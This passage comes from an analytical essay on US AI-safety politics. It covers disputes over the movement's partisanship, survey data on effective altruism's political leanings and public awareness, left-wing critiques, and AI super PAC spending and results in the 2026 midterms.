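Leicht argues that channelling money through a few visible organisations makes them easy to oppose. If AI safety consists of a small cluster of groups that share donors and a style, an opponent can single them out, raise money against them and offset their spending at a fraction of the cost. Candidates who watch such a fight learn to say nothing about AI. He cites a New York congressional primary in which both sides spent heavily and the safety movement's candidate lost.

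Allies can also limit what a movement can accept. Leicht's example is a draft bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and funded the government's testing centre, in return for overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. These groups had allied with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to defend state laws, and most of those allies would never trade those laws for rules about catastrophic risk. Leicht doubts the bill would have passed even without the groups' opposition, but he worries about the next politician who considers proposing a compromise.

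He wants many separate organisations with different donors, so that a security hawk, a pro-technology moderate and a left-wing populist can each find one to work with. He takes seriously the objection that a divided movement wastes its money and that one well-funded strategy might win. He also admits that planning how to spread rich people's political money looks undemocratic.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely says he thinks the fear of partisan allies is mistaken. He argues that a politician who adopts a popular issue benefits without hurting the issue. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his crackdown in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wingers said they disliked him but agreed. Lovely would fund groups on both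 sides. Companies often give to both parties, and he expects few groups to refuse money because the donor also supports their opponents.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that most Americans already want AI to change course. Worries about jobs and surveillance could lead them to care about the larger dangers, and politicians respond to what they think voters want.

Lovely's examples are well chosen, but the tariffs and the crackdown were Trump's own policies, which he could drop. To restrict AI, he would have to do something he thinks would hurt the stock market, and Lovely concedes that this will be exceedingly difficult. Trump's behaviour in the autumn fits both views, since he called the alarm a hoax but his task force commissioned a risk report.

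Lovely also makes an exception for famously partisan donors, such as Soros or Charles Koch. Sacks and the Bull Moose Project have worked hard to put Moskovitz in that category. They hadn't fully succeeded by May, when the chair of a conservative group that owed money to one of his grantees said she had never heard of him.

Leicht and Lovely agree that conservative groups need money, but they differ, mainly over whom the movement has to persuade. Leicht has in mind a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate, so senators from both parties must be able to defend it at home. Lovely is thinking of Trump, who may be able to stop the most advanced AI development on his own and has given way before when enough people were angry with him.

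## What the evidence says about the charge and its political cost

Effective altruists lean heavily to the left, and this is the best-supported part of the charge that AI safety is a Democratic project. In the movement's own 2024 survey, which 2,078 people took, 70 percent of respondents placed themselves on the left, 11.9 percent in the centre and 4.5 percent on the right, while 7.3 percent called themselves libertarians.

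People volunteer for the survey, and nobody has a membership list to check them against. The leftward lean was stronger two years earlier, when *EA Survey 2022* found 76.6 percent on the left and 2.9 percent on the right. But 3,567 people answered that time, so the change may only mean that some left-wingers stopped answering. American effective altruists, who matter most for a dispute in Washington, seem to lean further left than the rest, with about 37 on the left for every one on the right in one analysis. Youth explains little of this, because among Americans of the same generations Democrats outnumber Republicans by less than two to one.

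Still, the survey covers self-described effective altruists, who are only some of the people working on AI safety in Washington. It doesn't cover a Horizon fellow who has never attended a meeting of the movement, or Samuel Hammond, who defended the movement while at a right-of-centre think tank. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI policy staff as a group. The politics of the main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, are much easier to establish. He gave about $50 million in the 2024 election, almost all of it to help Democrats.

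### Did the work help one party?

An organisation with left-wing staff can still do work that both parties use. Horizon's placements suggest this, since the Washington Examiner counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The bill that critics most associated with the network in 2023, a plan to license developers of advanced AI, also came from both parties. Its sponsors were Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican from Missouri who had no reason to support a scheme for electing Democrats. Licensing might have protected the biggest AI companies, as Deborah Raji argued, but that is a complaint about industry, not partisanship.

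A Republican could still reasonably conclude that the network was more at ease with Democrats. RAND's drafts went into a Democratic president's executive order, and two senior people from the Georgetown think tank CSET worked in his White House. Until October 2025, Moskovitz's foundation declined to fund some right-of-centre policy work. It is less clear what the Democrats gained at the polls from reporting rules that few voters could have described. The network's donors and friendships leaned Democratic more than its requests to Congress did.

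### Critics on the left

When Trump's officials attacked effective altruism in September 2026, left-wing magazines joined in rather than defending it as a Democratic project. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, an essay for The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued that the movement had far worse excesses than the "doomerism" Trump complained about. He also mocked the right-wing site Breitbart for blaming far-left billionaires, because he did not believe Silicon Valley had any. Breitbart columnist John Nolte had written in May that the real existential risk was letting effective altruism reach its "sinister globalist goal".

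Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves.

People who take the dangers of AI very seriously have made a related complaint. In the AI Frontiers essay *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and was too open to handing the future to AI. He wanted "humanists" to lead instead. AI Frontiers has also published an essay by Dan Hendrycks warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Hendrycks was criticizing a philosophy associated with his own funder, since the Center for AI Safety, which he directs, received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

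The left's version of the charge is better documented than the right's. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy staff sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But these links support the charge much better for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole. By 2026, OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz were spending tens of millions of dollars to oppose the rules that safety groups wanted, which would be odd if those groups were a front for the industry.

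These essays are also limited evidence about the Democratic Party. Left-wing writers often criticise Democratic leaders, and a movement those writers dislike can still be useful to the party. At most, the essays show that effective altruism had few allies on the left when the administration attacked it.

### Would Republicans have objected anyway?

Opponents of AI rules used the funding ties effectively, but they might have opposed the rules even if the ties had not existed. The table compares the ties with four other possible causes of the opposition. Each cause would have produced opposition at somewhat different times and from different Republicans.

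| Possible cause | When opposition should have grown | Which Republicans should have objected most |
|---|---|---|
| Funding ties | After Politico's report of 13 October 2023 | Those who knew about the donors, and mainly to groups with the donors' money |
| Biden's authorship of the rules | From his order of 30 October 2023 until Trump revoked it | Nearly all of them, but mainly to Biden's own measures |
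| Industry money | As lobbying grew in 2024, and again after the super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 | Those whom the industry supported |
| Competition with China | Whenever rules threatened to slow American companies | Security hawks, who should still have favoured limits on chip exports |
| Trump's own stance | When Trump spoke | Those who depended on him most |

Politico's report and Biden's order came only 17 days apart, so we can't tell from when the opposition began which of them mattered more, but later events help. Republicans promised in July 2024 to repeal the order without mentioning any donor, and Ted Cruz's long letter to RAND referred to effective altruism only once. Trump revoked the order but kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name and later ordered some similar tasks himself. This is what we would expect if Republicans objected more to Biden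 than to testing AI models. But Biden's authorship can't explain why the attacks grew sharper in October 2025, nine months after Trump revoked the order.

Industry money fits that date better. Leading the Future had started two months before David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, though Sacks had already attacked "Effective Altruist" billionaires around midyear. But the network's spending doesn't identify which Republicans objected. The network supports candidates from both parties, and in 2026 it spent $571,000 on Joe Morelle, the New York Democrat who said in September that Republicans "should be ashamed" of their inaction on AI. It spent another $259,000 on Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had drafted a federal AI law with a Democrat.

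Leading the Future also endorsed Senator Mike Rounds, who had a Horizon fellow in his office in 2023. Its operatives would have known the stories about Horizon well, and they would have had little reason to help Rounds if hosting a fellow had marked a Republican as an ally of the "doomers".

Competition with China helps explain why Republicans disagreed among themselves. A senator who wants to stay ahead of China may oppose slowing AI development but support limits on selling China advanced chips, which many effective altruists also want. Jim Banks, the Republican who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, fits this pattern, whereas Sacks favoured freer sales.

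The administration's worry about the stock market explains its position in September 2026 better than China does. Futrelle wrote that Trump began denouncing AI's critics after Dario Amodei's call to "pace" development sent chip stocks plunging. Futrelle is hostile to Trump, but his explanation agrees with Nolan and Forlini's. By October, Trump's own task force had commissioned a report on AI risks. The administration's position followed Trump's moods and the markets more closely than any new information about the donors.

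Republicans in Congress who called for action that September, such as Nathaniel Moran and Susan Collins, talked about weighing AI's benefits against its risks, not about donors. But they wanted something done, so they had no motive to bring up a movement their president was attacking. Their party's leaders mostly did nothing, and their reasons can't be inferred from inaction alone.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws is perhaps the best evidence that the funding ties had not turned Republicans against AI rules in general. By then reporters had been writing about the ties for almost two years, and Cruz had published his letter. The margin probably overstates senators' opposition to the ban, because they like to join a winning side, but the vote would still be very hard to explain if the ties had had that effect.

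The funding ties did some traceable damage. In Transformer's view, accusations about Humans First's backers helped split the group. Other costs would leave no record, such as a Republican aide turning down a meeting because of who funds the visitor's think tank.

### How many Americans had heard of effective altruism?

Very few Americans knew what effective altruism was before Trump's officials attacked it. Most of the figures on this come from Rethink Priorities, a research group that is part of the movement and has received money from it. The group has an interest in how the public sees effective altruism, but no obvious interest in reporting that almost nobody has heard of it.

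People often claim to recognise terms they have never heard. In Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey of early 2025, 8 percent of American adults said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. They therefore asked people who recognised "effective altruism" and thought they understood it to explain it, and counted only those whose answers showed some knowledge.

The earliest figures in the table come from Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, a survey taken in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. After the collapse, the pollster YouGov reported that 22 percent of Americans were familiar with the movement. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, Rethink Priorities called this "exceptionally unlikely to be true". It had by then run several more surveys to see whether the scandal had raised awareness.

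| When | Who asked | People asked | Said they had heard of it | Could show that they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Rethink Priorities | 6,130 | 19 percent | 2.6 percent |
| After FTX's collapse | YouGov | 1,000 | 22 percent | Not checked |
| February to April 2025 | Rethink Priorities | about 5,600 | 12 percent | 1 to 2 percent |

The researchers thought even the 2.6 percent was probably too high, so the figures don't prove that awareness fell, but they make it unlikely that the movement became widely known because of FTX. In 2025, 4 percent of adults claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy, compared with 59 percent for the Gates Foundation. Sam Bankman-Fried was better known than Open Philanthropy, at 20 percent, but awareness of him was declining.

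Among the few who knew the movement, at least 65 percent viewed it favourably and between 20 and 28 percent unfavourably. People who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower than people who hadn't. In the previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, nine respondents mentioned FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the very small group who did. FTX may have put them off, or it may have been how they first heard of effective altruism.

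The 2025 survey also described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it, naming global poverty, factory farming and risks such as AI as its causes. The Republicans were less favorable than the Democrats, but half of them liked the description and only 10 percent disliked it. Among the Democrats, 67 percent liked it and 4 percent disliked it.

Approval had fallen slightly since the summer of 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The attacks on Anthropic came later, so they can't have caused the decline. The Trump administration was dismantling the American foreign aid agency during the interviews, so people may have been reacting more to the words "global poverty" than to "artificial intelligence".

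The best way to measure how much the funding ties hurt AI safety groups politically would be an experiment. Researchers would show people the same argument for an AI law, name Moskovitz as the funder to some of them and a conservative donor or nobody to others, and compare how much each group trusted the argument. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though it would be cheap to run and the funders have good reason to want the answer.

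Sacks's phrases could do political harm among a few thousand aides, donors and reporters even if most voters had no idea what he was talking about. Public awareness was low, but the 2025 survey found that it was highest among men, people aged 25 to 45, high earners and graduates of top universities. Congressional offices, newsrooms and investment firms employ many such people.

The survey also predates the Pentagon's slogan, and a president's supporters can quickly learn the name of a new opponent. Nolan and Forlini asked whether the administration would neutralise effective altruism or give it "the biggest platform it's ever had". Repeating the 2025 survey would show which has happened.

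### Fear of AI after the attacks

The administration doesn't seem to have persuaded the public to stop worrying about AI. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini reported in late September 2026, 63 percent of Americans believed that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This is effective altruism's best-known worry, and far more Americans shared it than knew what effective altruism was.

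Nolan and Forlini thought hostility to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began. They may be right, but one poll can't show a change. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown had also reached the public that month, and either could have frightened more people than the Pentagon's post reassured. "At least a moderate risk" is also a broad category, and people who choose it may still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

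Nolan and Forlini also reported a fear that the attacks would break up the agreement forming between the parties on AI rules. Before September, the parties' voters were only five points apart on guardrails in the AI Policy Institute poll that encouraged Humans First. If voters were coming to see AI safety as a partisan issue, that gap would widen. To find out, pollsters would need to ask both parties' voters the same question again.

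### The money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first in which supporters and opponents of AI rules both spent heavily. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. By late June it had raised over $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

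Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has considerable backing from Anthropic. Amodei himself gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of federal election records. Both networks have one arm for each party.

The safety side was not very open about its other donors. Anthropic had barred Public First's nonprofit from spending the company's $20 million on elections, so that money could not have paid for the super PACs' campaigns. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the real source was still undisclosed when the super PACs had spent $3.48 million. They later spent many times that amount. Safety advocates are in a weak position to complain about the industry's dark money while voters can't see who funds the safety side.

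The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future spent about $27 million of that, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. The two sides' spending in these primaries was fairly close, although safety groups had long described themselves as hopelessly outspent and probably still were in lobbying.

More than $21 million of the primary money went into one contest, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Stan's figures, which add up to slightly more, show that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

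The result embarrassed both networks. Public First had put well over half of its primary money behind one candidate, who lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, but the winner, Lasher, also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety. Because both men were running in a Democratic primary, the contest can't show whether safety money hurts a candidate among Republicans.

After New York, the industry became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at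 the end.

### What the results can show

Anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). They gained at least seven Senate seats. The morning after the election, the technology blogger Lex Friedman (2026) noted in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that NBC projected Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993.

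The competitive general election race on which Leading the Future's network spent the most was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First, which had helped pay for the fight and wanted donors to believe it had won, described the night's results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

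Stan reported, citing a tally by Fortune, that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. The losers included Republicans backed by safety money. Democrats did well enough that year to win a Senate seat in South Carolina, and Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever paid for their advertisements. Collins, who had spoken of AI's dangers in September, lost her seat in Maine. Neither her defeat nor Graham's proves whether caution about AI is popular with voters.

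Some of the figures quoted after the election also need careful reading. Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics and sharply criticizes the crypto industry, reported that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $250 million. The side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). About $170 million of that money was crypto's, so the losses are stronger evidence about crypto's spending than about AI's.

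White's follow-up, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), gives reason to be cautious about the opposite kind of claim. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC network, told a newsletter that it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Any network can build a good record by giving to candidates who are already likely to win, and Leading the Future's preference for safe seats would inflate its record in the same way.

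Republican primaries would be a fairer test of the charge against AI safety. All the candidates would belong to the same party, so a national swing between parties would not affect the results, and the voters would be those most likely to resent money connected with effective altruism. If candidates with safety money did worse than similar candidates without it, the funding ties would be a plausible reason. The largest test of this kind in 2026, however, was a Democratic primary in Manhattan.

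### The label in campaign advertisements

Democratic advertisements attacked the AI industry's money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governor's races in which Democrats used messages about holding technology companies to account. Some estimates put the cost at $60 million. By its count, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Most of the new advertisements linked AI and data centres to the cost of living or corruption in Washington, though some warned about AI's dangers. One in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC.

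Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, and its report urged Democrats to continue after the election. The group had a strong incentive to make the trend look large, and "tech accountability" is a loose enough category to allow that. The report also left out Republican advertisements, where an attack on effective altruism would most likely have appeared. We therefore can't use its count to determine how often candidates used the label. A consultant would have had little reason to recommend the label, since by the most recent estimate one or two adults in a hundred could have said what it meant.

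In these advertisements, a funding link became a political liability for candidates the industry supported. Democrats made an issue of AI by running against data centres and Trump's rich friends, which they could do without help from effective altruists. If caution about AI is becoming a Democratic position, that campaign and Trump's posts probably contributed more to the change than a decade of Open Philanthropy grants.

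The ballot measures held the same day suggest that voters themselves were not so neatly divided. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state votes, which had no party labels on the ballot question. But they were voting on buildings in their own communities, and a person can oppose a data centre without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.
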